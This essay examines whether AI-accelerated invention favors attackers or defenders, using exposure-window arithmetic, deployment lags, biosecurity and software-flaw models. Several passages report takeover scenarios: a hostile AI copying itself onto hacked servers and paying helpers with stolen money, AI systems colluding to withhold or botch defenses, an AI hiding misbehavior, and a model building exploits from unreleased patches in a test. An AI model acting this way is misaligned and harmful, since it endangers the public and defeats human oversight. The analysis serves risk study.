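# Whether Defenses Keep Pace with Attacks When AI Speeds Up the Invention of Both

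## Invention, deployment and what AI may speed up

In strategic studies, the field that examines war and military policy, the offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack in a given domain, such as land warfare, computer networks or disease. The concept is now also applied to artificial intelligence (AI), which already does part of the work of scientific and engineering research. If AI comes to speed up research in general, many inventions could arrive in a much shorter span than at past rates (a "compression"), and new ways to do harm could appear at nearly the same time as new ways to prevent it. Some researchers expect this to help attackers, others expect it to help defenders, and a third group doubts that one answer holds for every technology.

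### Offense, defense and the balance between them

Offense here means an attempt to harm, seize or disable something that others want to keep. Defense is whatever prevents the attempt or limits the damage. The balance between them compares their costs. Suppose one country spends an extra million dollars on forces that could attack. If its neighbor can cancel the gain for half a million, defense has the advantage; if the neighbor must spend three million, offense does. The balance doesn't by itself settle who wins, because a rich defender can still hold out while spending three times as much as the attacker.

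The best-known treatment of the idea is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms for its own protection often makes its neighbors less secure, and they arm in turn. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's argument, explains that states with compatible goals can still end up at war this way. Jervis held that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether defensive postures look different from offensive ones. These two factors give four possible worlds, and geography and technology influence which of them states live in. The most dangerous is the one where offense has the advantage and nobody can tell a defensive build-up from preparations for an invasion.

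Offensive and defensive inventions are especially hard to tell apart in software and biology, because one technology often serves both sides. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that find flaws in software, which a program's owner can use to repair it and an intruder can use to break in. Chan and colleagues ask whether defenders can use such an invention before harmful uses spread, which is a more useful question than whether it is offensive or defensive.

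Some scholars question the usual assumption that an offensive advantage makes the world more dangerous. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which a larger offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. Some scholars also credit the spread of nuclear weapons with keeping the peace through deterrence, though others dispute this. Both arguments are about states, which have territory and populations to lose. They apply poorly to small groups that nobody can find or threaten, and much of the worry about AI concerns such groups.

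### A thing that works and a thing that protects

Invention is the point at which a technology first works. Deployment is everything that follows until the technology has its intended effect, including producing it, installing it and getting people to adopt it. The deployment lag is the time from invention to that effect, and attacks and defenses both have one.

A fraudulent email that imitates a bank has a very short lag between invention and deployment. Once the wording has fooled one person, the sender can mail it to a million addresses the same afternoon, and needs only a handful of replies. A patch for a web browser, which removes a flaw in the software, has a longer lag. An engineer may write it in a day, but it protects nobody until the browser's maker has tested and released it, and then only the people who have installed it.

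During that lag the patch can even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The model worked backward from patches that had not yet reached users and built working exploits (methods of taking advantage of a flaw) for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

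Deployment lags don't always favor the attacker. An email provider can block a fraudulent message for all its customers within hours, while a country that knows how to build a nuclear weapon still needs years of industrial work to produce an arsenal. Safety depends on the exposure window, the time during which an attack is usable and the defense against it is not yet in place. Its length depends on when each side's invention arrives and how long each side then takes to deploy it. AI may shorten research by one factor (the invention speed-up) and deployment by a very different one (the deployment speed-up).

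### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, and they estimate its growth from two trends. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends allow a workforce of equally able AI systems to grow 25-fold a year, which is an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human growth rate. While AI does only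 a small share of the world's research, its growth adds little to the total. Once AI's share rivals that of humans, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades and possible much sooner, AI accounts for nearly all the growth.

Progress rises less than proportionally with research effort, because the easy discoveries go first, so each further step takes more effort, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model from growth economics and find that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. AI research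 effort still grows about fivefold a year. That comes to ten million-fold in a decade, which in their model is enough for more than three hundred years of progress at current rates. A later passage of the paper puts the low case at ten billion-fold.

One objection is that research also takes physical work and time, such as running experiments, building pilot plants and waiting for patients in drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect some fields to speed up more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology should speed up most because they can advance through reasoning and simulation. High-energy physics and drug development should speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments. Abundant AI labor would still help these fields through better-designed experiments, fuller use of old data and, eventually, laboratory robots. To allow for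 the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in research effort tenfold, and even the conservative scenario easily exceeds that requirement.

The argument depends heavily on that tenfold allowance, which is an assumption. If a result requires a two-year trial, more thinking can bring it closer only up to a point. Their stronger reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough advances in the computational fields would add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

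This reply may well save the headline claim, but an average is of limited help for judging safety because attacks and defenses come from particular fields. If a new danger comes from software or simulation and the protection against it has to pass through clinical trials, the danger arrives before the protection. The reverse can happen when a weapon needs years of laboratory work but the tool for detecting it is a computer program.

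### What does not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technological change will speed up while people still think, learn and talk at their usual speed and many institutions keep their fixed schedules. They call this problem asymmetric acceleration. If every process ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order and only the dates would change. To illustrate the asymmetry, they imagine that the technological change of 1925 to 2025 takes its full hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Equivalently, if the century's events were compressed into ten years, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

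Deployment depends heavily on these slow parts, since people have to approve, pay for, install and tolerate a protection. Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that hurried officials may adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. But they also note that rapid progress could push governments to reform, and that better AI forecasting could help societies adapt.

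The physical side of deployment isn't fixed either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the surge in research to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories and more robots with little human labor. If they are right, manufacturing and installing a defense would also take less time. That change would come later, though, because people have to help build the first capable robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that early stage to be gradual. Faster factories also wouldn't shorten the part of the lag spent persuading people.

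### How far AI research automation has come

By late 2026 one field, AI research itself, had a measured speed-up. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check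 the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling is far short of a century in a decade, but it implies a much larger speedup in research labor, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI models improve through more computing power and better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. For overall progress to double, methods must therefore improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's rough guess for the current speedup in labor is tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain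 that Anthropic's staff report.

So speeding up researchers' labor roughly tenfold speeds up results about twofold in a field whose experiments run on computers. The gain would presumably be smaller where experiments involve animals, patients or concrete.

Other tests show where automation is still limited. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15 percent of the human technique's gain. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker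 on tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The gap may not last long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's assessment was the largest reason they changed their minds.

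### Why the order of arrival matters

If research speeds up unevenly, people may be able to influence which parts speed up most. This is the idea behind differential technology development, a strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that protection comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it further in 2022. The order can matter even if all of these technologies will eventually be invented. The same vaccine may prevent many more deaths if it exists before an engineered virus does than if it arrives two years after.

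Chan and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Suppose AI can help malicious actors build weapons of mass destruction and help authorities predict when and how those actors will strike. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons development, faster AI research is a net benefit, because a stronger defense would be available at each level of danger. They are less optimistic about AI safety research. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehavior, so safety research may also be harder to speed up. This fits METR's results, in which AI does best on work with a clear test of success. It is uncertain how far the pattern extends to other defenses. For instance, researchers can measure a vaccine's protection well, but doing so takes a long time.

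Whether a defense arrives before an attack also depends on how quickly it can be deployed. A defense invented five years before the attack it counters won't be ready in time if it takes ten years to install. Some technologies, such as tools that find software flaws, serve both sides, so speeding up their development for defenders also speeds it up for attackers, though it may be possible to give defenders access first.

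Suppose none of this steering happens, and AI speeds up research on attacks and defenses by the same factor. Neither side gains a lead in research, so any advantage would have to come from deployment. An attacker may need only one working copy of an attack, while a defender often has to get a defense to millions of people whose lives and decisions AI has not sped up.

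## The case that faster invention favors attackers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against the view that broad access to AI would strengthen defense, because they think attackers hold large advantages in biology and critical infrastructure. An intruder needs only one overlooked flaw in a power grid, while the operator has to find and fix them all. They expect a cure for an engineered pathogen to come after the pathogen, because developing one is long and complex work, and many natural viruses still have no cure.

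They also point to past attempts to build an impermeable shield against nuclear missiles, which were expensive and failed. This supports the point about numbers, since a city is still destroyed if one warhead in ten gets through. It has little to do with speed, because the attempts never produced a working shield that could have been deployed too late.

### One attacker is enough

An attacker has to succeed at only one of the many weak points that defenders must secure. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) call this the many-to-one problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a report for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. Economists would call such protection a weakest-link good, because it is only as strong as the smallest contribution to it.

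The imbalance is even greater in biology, because a contagious agent spreads from person to person without further effort by whoever released it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the response requires organizing detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people, and that much of the damage comes before that can be done. He is more hopeful about computer networks, where he thinks defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

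AI may also increase the number of possible attackers. Amodei argues that mass killing takes motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. If AI can guide an untrained person through the work step by step, lack of ability would no longer stop people who have the motive. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general form of this worry.

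The chance that someone attempts such an attack depends heavily on how many people have the skill, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in any year one capable person in ten million would make an attempt. If a thousand people have the skill, the yearly chance of an attempt is one in ten thousand. If AI gives the skill to ten million people, the yearly chance is 63 percent.

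Amodei raises what may be the best objection to this, which is that unskilled people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of laboratory work and may not want a weapon that could infect them too. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but considers the attackers' impatience weak protection because it takes only one person with a rare motive to carry out an attack.

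### Laws, purchases and trial and error

Attackers can also skip steps that defenders can't. Otto and SammyDMartin consider an extreme case in which some AI systems are powerful enough to take over the world and others, loyal to law-abiding owners, try to stop them. The loyal systems would have to work within the law, which would limit them whoever their owners were. A security company's AI might have few legal options outside its clients' own servers. A police AI could act only after somebody had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory. An army's AI could act abroad, but might start a war. A hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and pay human helpers with stolen money.

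Legislators could loosen the rules, but Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules might endanger citizens and would be hard to pass. The law also gives defenders advantages that criminals lack, such as legitimate funding, public credibility and help from the authorities. The report doesn't settle which effect is larger, and concludes overall that the balance remains uncertain.

Its boldest claim, the "single domain theorem," is that defense as a whole fails if attackers can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to know whether any domain meets the condition. Otto and SammyDMartin are unsure, though they find it plausible that an extremely deadly biological weapon would. In their ratings, which they call speculative, biology strongly favors attackers, computer networks moderately favor them, and the balance in physical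 defense depends on context. If AI speeds up research in every field at once, attackers also get more domains in which to look for a decisive win.

Human attackers have a milder version of the same freedom. Unlike defenders, they don't have to hold public tenders, get approval from an ethics board, or keep a hospital running while they work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that operators often can't install a patch in time because a system has to run without interruption, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version.

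Societies usually make a technology safer by using early versions and fixing what goes wrong. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, argues that this method isn't really available for technologies whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. Even for lesser dangers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be too slow, because institutions learn by trial and error over decades. Digital technology already develops faster than the laws and customs that govern it, and they think a technology explosion would make this "pacing problem" ten times worse.

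Acting sooner doesn't by itself solve this problem for governments. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Faster research makes waiting riskier but doesn't produce evidence about the risks any sooner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that policymakers' early steps on AI are already at least a year behind the technology.

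MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that faster progress would create distinctive problems, largely because people would struggle to make decisions fast enough, but they do not say it would be worse than progress at the usual pace. How much harm slow decisions do depends on when attacks and defenses arrive.

### How compression changes the exposure window

Let tA and tD be the dates on which somebody invents an attack and the defense against it, and let LA and LD be their deployment lags. The attack becomes usable at tA + LA, and the defense is in place at tD + LD. The exposure window W is the difference:

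W = (tD + LD) − (tA + LA)

If W is positive, it gives the number of years during which people face the attack without the defense. If W is negative, the defense is ready before the attack, and there is no window. Grouping the invention dates and the lags separately gives:

W = (tD − tA) + (LD − LA)

Now suppose AI makes invention k times faster and deployment m times faster. The gap between the inventions shrinks by the first factor and the gap between the lags by the second:

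W = (tD − tA)/k + (LD − LA)/m

Suppose a defense takes eight years to deploy and an attack takes one, and invention becomes ten times faster while deployment doesn't speed up at all (k = 10, m = 1). These numbers are made up, but eight years is realistic for some defenses. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process.

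| Date of the defense's invention | At the old pace | With invention ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before the attack | 3 years early | 6 years late |
| Same time as the attack | 7 years late | 7 years late |
| 10 years after the attack | 17 years late | 8 years late |

The ten-year gaps in the first column are at the old pace; compression shortens each to one year. At the old pace, a defense with a ten-year head start is invented in year 0 and in place by year 8. The attack is invented in year 10 and usable in year 11, three years too late to do harm. Under compression, the attack is invented in year 1 and usable in year 2, but the defense, though invented first, still isn't in place until year 8.

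When an attack and its defense are invented at the same time, compression doesn't change the window, because there is no research gap to shorten. When the defense would be invented ten years after the attack, compression cuts that wait to one year and shrinks the window from 17 years to 8.

As research speeds up, all three windows approach seven years, the difference between the two deployment lags. A defense must then be invented seven calendar years before the attack to be ready in time. If invention runs ten times faster, those seven years hold seventy years of research at the old pace. Letting attackers also deploy ten times faster would add only 0.9 years to each window, because their lag was just one year.

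So compression lengthens some windows and shortens others. If the three cases are equally common, total exposure falls slightly, from 24 years (0 + 7 + 17) to 21 (6 + 7 + 8). The timing argument is strongest for dangers that defenders already know how to counter but haven't yet countered. When nobody knows how to counter a danger, faster invention shortens the exposure instead. The claim that faster invention is bad for defenders across the board therefore needs another argument, and the best candidate is the number of dangers that would arrive together.

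### Many windows at once

The average number of unanswered threats at any moment is the rate at which new threats arrive multiplied by how long each one goes unanswered. If each goes unanswered for seven years and one arrives per decade, the average is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so some years have one unanswered threat and others have none. If ten arrive per decade, the average is 1 × 7 = 7, and every year has unanswered threats.

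MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these threats might include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals and machines that assemble materials with atomic precision. They note that a drone swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. They also think that an explosion of new technology would raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, though they stress that some technologies would reduce it.

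Crowding alone doesn't increase total exposure. Ten threats with seven-year windows add up to seventy years of exposure whether they arrive over a century or a decade. If each open window carries a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack, the expected number of attacks is 1.4 in both cases. But the risk in any one year rises from about 1.4 percent, with an average of 0.7 windows open, to about 13 percent with seven open. Attacks that come close together also leave less time to recover and to learn from the last one. The threats compete for the same defenders too, and that competition does increase total exposure.

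Suppose that two of the eight years of deployment go to a safety review, and that the agency in charge can review only one defense at a time. If a new defense arrives once a decade, none has to wait. If one arrives every year, the second waits a year for its review to begin, the third waits two years and the tenth waits nine. The tenth defense then takes 17 years to deploy instead of 8, and if it was invented at the same time as the attack it counters, its window is 16 years instead of 7. Across all ten, the average window grows from 7 years to 11.5 and total exposure from 70 years to 115, even though the agency still completes each review in two years.

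Amodei predicts that AI would greatly increase the number of drug candidates, which would "jam or overload" the regulatory system without reform. Software has a similar bottleneck. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that the most advanced AI can already find flaws faster than people can patch them. Early access to such AI gives defenders more time, but they waste it if nobody sorts the findings and gets usable fixes to the people who need them.

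*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organizations that lag behind in computer security, starts from the observation that attackers lack the capacity to exploit all the available software flaws. Some organizations have therefore been safe mainly because nobody got around to attacking them. AI can give attackers the labor they lack, and if the study's title describes the future accurately, it will do so before it replaces defenders' old equipment and overworked staff.

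### What the argument assumes

These calculations assume that every attack needs its own defense, which is too pessimistic for some fields. Lamps that disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light, one of the measures MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, could work against many pathogens, including some that don't exist yet. One installation might then close several windows of vulnerability, or prevent them from opening. The argument is stronger where each defense must be designed for a specific attack, as a software patch is for a specific flaw.

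The case for attackers also assumes that they use the speed available to them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intruder trying to get past successive defenses before being detected. The chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect the intruder compared with how fast the intruder advances, especially when there are few layers of defense. But intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow them further by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. The paper concludes that it is unclear which side AI will speed up more, since many tactics on both sides are already fast.

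The attackers' advantage could also be temporary. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, who heads the AI security company Irregular, distinguishes the long-run balance in computer security from the balance over the next few years. Lahav argues that AI is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity, whatever the eventual outcome. This is compatible with the formula, in which every window eventually closes, but a six-year window is long enough for attackers to do a lot of damage.

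One response is to reduce k. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Amodei also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools against careless or malicious uses of AI.

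In the illustration, if invention slows from ten times the old pace to five, the defense with the head start arrives five years late instead of six. Doubling the speed of deployment helps much more, cutting the delay from six years to two and a half. The two remedies reduce crowding equally when attack and defense arrive together, since each halves the average number of open windows from 7 to 3.5. Amodei's proposal deals largely with AI systems that their own developers might fail to control. Much of the missing defense against that risk is itself research, so extra time before the next model may help more than the illustration suggests.

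The most important assumption is that m stays much smaller than k. If deployment also became ten times faster, every window would shrink to a tenth of its old length. The defense with the head start would again be early, by about four months, and the other two would be late by 0.7 and 1.7 years. Even a sevenfold speed-up in deployment would be enough to get the defense with the head start in place on time.

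Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes this assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the *AI 2027* scenario, the technologies emerging by 2030 include nanobots and Dyson swarms, which are vast collections of solar panels orbiting the sun. Buterin argues that efficiency gains on that scale should also make people more optimistic that protections against disease can be widely deployed, including early detection by sequencing viruses in real time.

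The reply is convincing for delays in manufacturing and installation, but weaker for procedural delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Faster manufacturing wouldn't have brought the meeting forward, though changing the rule might have.

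## The case that faster invention favors defenders

Buterin's argument about installing protections is part of a wider objection to *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a hostile AI spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities in mid-2030 and kills most people within hours, even though cures for cancer and aging have arrived by 2029. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin calls this inconsistent because a world with such medicine would also be much better at stopping infections. In the forecast, the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same.

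### Both sides get the technology

Buterin starts from protections that exist or are under development, such as air filters, ultraviolet lamps and tests that warn people within hours of infection. Buterin's rough guess is that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, early warning and quarantine by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. If each carrier would otherwise infect 15 people, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

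These figures assume near-universal coverage. If each measure reaches only half of the transmission it could reduce, clean air leaves 62.5 percent of transmission (0.5 + 0.5/4), a 1.6-fold cut. The same calculation gives a 1.5-fold cut for early warning and a 1.2-fold cut for immunity. Together they cut transmission 2.9-fold, and each carrier still infects about five people, so the argument works only if the equipment is in most buildings.

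Buterin thinks the defense could be installed by 2030, because the world's second-strongest AI should be able to install it. The defense also doesn't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail may deter it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small group that wants to kill at random, because the group would count a partial success as a success.

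Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a well-intentioned rival AI could prepare countermeasures quickly enough, but doubts that one would exist. By that stage the leading companies might have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business, and a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. Abram Demski adds, in the discussion under the post, that the defensive technologies would come from AI systems. If the best systems all worked together against people, they could fail to produce the one defense that mattered, or produce a poor version of it.

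Tom Davidson replies there that six months matters little when physical infrastructure takes years to build. This is a good answer if the attacker also has to build things, but it is less reassuring about a pathogen, which spreads without infrastructure.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. He added that if growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens, and after a sudden leap the leader may be able to take over before anyone else has made the same discovery. Suppose, for example, that a follower reaches each stage six months after the leader. The leader is twice as capable if capabilities double every six months, but 64 times as capable once they double every month. An acceleration in research could therefore undo the parity on which Buterin's argument depends.

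### Defensive acceleration

Buterin introduced his broader program, d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). It is a form of differential technology development in which the protections shouldn't require giving more power to a central authority. In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, and gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

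The follow-up opens with a story set in 2042, in which nearly all the slow work is done before a new virus appears. The day after scientists sequence the virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because heavy air filtering is already in place. Enough people wear a mask when a tester beeps, or stay home when they test positive, that the outbreak disappears in two months.

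The criticism of the 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that people could build all of this in half a century, but AI may match humans in three years and far surpass them three years later. On that schedule, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin would start with legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, arguing that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

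Wartime urgency could also shorten the procedural delays that faster factories can't, since governments at war do skip procedures. But wartime mode usually requires a visible threat. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He points out that even Covid didn't halt laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous or lead to massive investment in defenses against the next pandemic. If people will deploy a defense quickly only after the first attack, it will come too late to stop that attack.

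Kokotajlo agrees with most of Buterin's policy conclusions but disputes his preference for passive protection, which Buterin calls armoring the sheep rather than hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

### Money, computing power and access

Defenders can usually outspend attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a projection of $213 billion in computer security spending for 2025, which no criminal group could match. If AI turns money and computing power into research, the richer side should get more research done.

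Defenders also have lawful access to what they protect. A software company can read its own source code, run as many tests as it likes without setting off alarms, and fix the flaws it finds. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), language models make it cheaper for defenders examining whole codebases to understand the code, build test cases and demonstrate what a flaw could do. Sorting the findings and fixing the flaws remain the bottleneck.

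Defenders can also cooperate more openly than attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) observes that when one defender shares a discovery, the others benefit, whereas attackers who share their methods risk revealing them to their targets. That risk matters less when a flaw is in hardware, which can be difficult to patch.

But the money is unevenly spread. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Large suppliers can make up for some of this. When Apple or Google improves its products, customers become safer without a security team of their own. But many customers also run software and equipment that nobody else maintains, and their suppliers can't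 fix that.

Outside software, more resources may not produce a defense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts the behavior of proteins. Even a very capable one may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The defender's lead can also vanish if a technology approaches a performance ceiling, because extra computing power then does little to improve the better-funded AI.

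### How many flaws are left to find

Spending money to find software flaws brings lasting safety only if the flaws eventually become scarce. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) recounts that Eric Rescorla asked in 2004 whether looking for security holes was a good idea. If a program contains very many flaws, removing one hardly changes the total, and an attacker is unlikely to have been relying on that one.

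The evidence is mixed on whether a program's flaws run out as people find and fix them. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study by Ozment and Schechter of 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system, over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in the original code became significantly less frequent, so that code did improve. But half of the flaws survived for at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding more. Rescorla had found no comparable decline in two widely used web servers. Other researchers argue from the theory of computation that the supply of undiscovered flaws is practically unlimited, and *Vulnerability Abundance* adds a program constructed to illustrate the point. That example provides little evidence about whether flaws would run out in an ordinary, carefully maintained program.

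*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) expresses the difference between old and new code in an equation. Let U be the number of hidden flaws in a system, η the number that enter each year, and χ the number that disappear for other reasons, for instance because the owner retires old software. Searchers normally find a fraction λ of the hidden flaws each year, and AI multiplies that by k:

dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

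If no new flaws enter, U falls toward zero as search exhausts the stock. If new flaws keep entering at a steady rate, U settles at (η − χ)/(kλ), where inflow equals outflow.

Suppose a system gains 100 flaws a year, and defenders find and remove a tenth of the hidden ones annually. If flaws disappear no other way, the number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000. If AI makes the search ten times faster, that number falls toward 100. Discoveries rise from 100 a year to 1,000 at first, then fall to about 145 after three years and 106 after five. The surge in discoveries that overwhelms repair teams is therefore temporary, provided the amount of new code stays the same.

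The number of new flaws may not stay the same, however. Lohn expects that AI could increase the number of targets if it speeds up software development. If the system above gained 1,000 flaws a year instead of 100, it would still have 1,000 hidden flaws despite the faster search. Repairs can also add flaws. In tests with four Claude models, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that 15 to 22 percent of repairs introduced at least one new finding. With one set of instructions, 100 repairs produced about 28 new findings on average. If repairing those went equally badly, clearing the original 100 would take about 140 repairs, so the stock would still shrink.

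### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can also prevent some kinds of flaws. In older programming languages such as C, a faulty program can write past the end of its allotted memory, and an intruder may be able to exploit this to run their own instructions. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or stopping the program when it attempts such a write. Using these languages lowers η in the equation. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* mentions a 2025 proposal to translate old code into them automatically.

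In formal verification, a developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it in every case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. *After Cheap Discovery* summarizes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that a proof permanently rules out a category of flaw, while a patch removes one instance. Chlipala adds that cheaper discovery of flaws exposes neglected software to attackers but also lets developers scan their code before releasing it.

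Buterin expects this to decide the long-run balance between attack and defense. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* that developers with good enough tools will find all the flaws before release, leaving none for attackers to find later. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. The evidence is also thin, since the essay's chart of falling error rates comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled.

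A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. An electronic lock proven to open only for the correct code will still open for a thief who watched the owner type it. Buterin concedes that flaws will persist because human intentions are hard to state precisely, and because companies will often use cheaper programming to write more software instead of safer software. But he thinks neither problem applies to a narrow question such as whether an outsider can take control of a life-support system. If vast numbers of superintelligent AI systems couldn't write secure code for such a system, he argues, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes.

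This reply works better for new systems than for old ones. For example, a verified controller protects a water plant only after the plant installs it in place of the old one.

### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Even without proofs, defenders might benefit if both sides do more of what they already do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model invasions and software attacks in which attacker and defender increase their investments in proportion. In these models, growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

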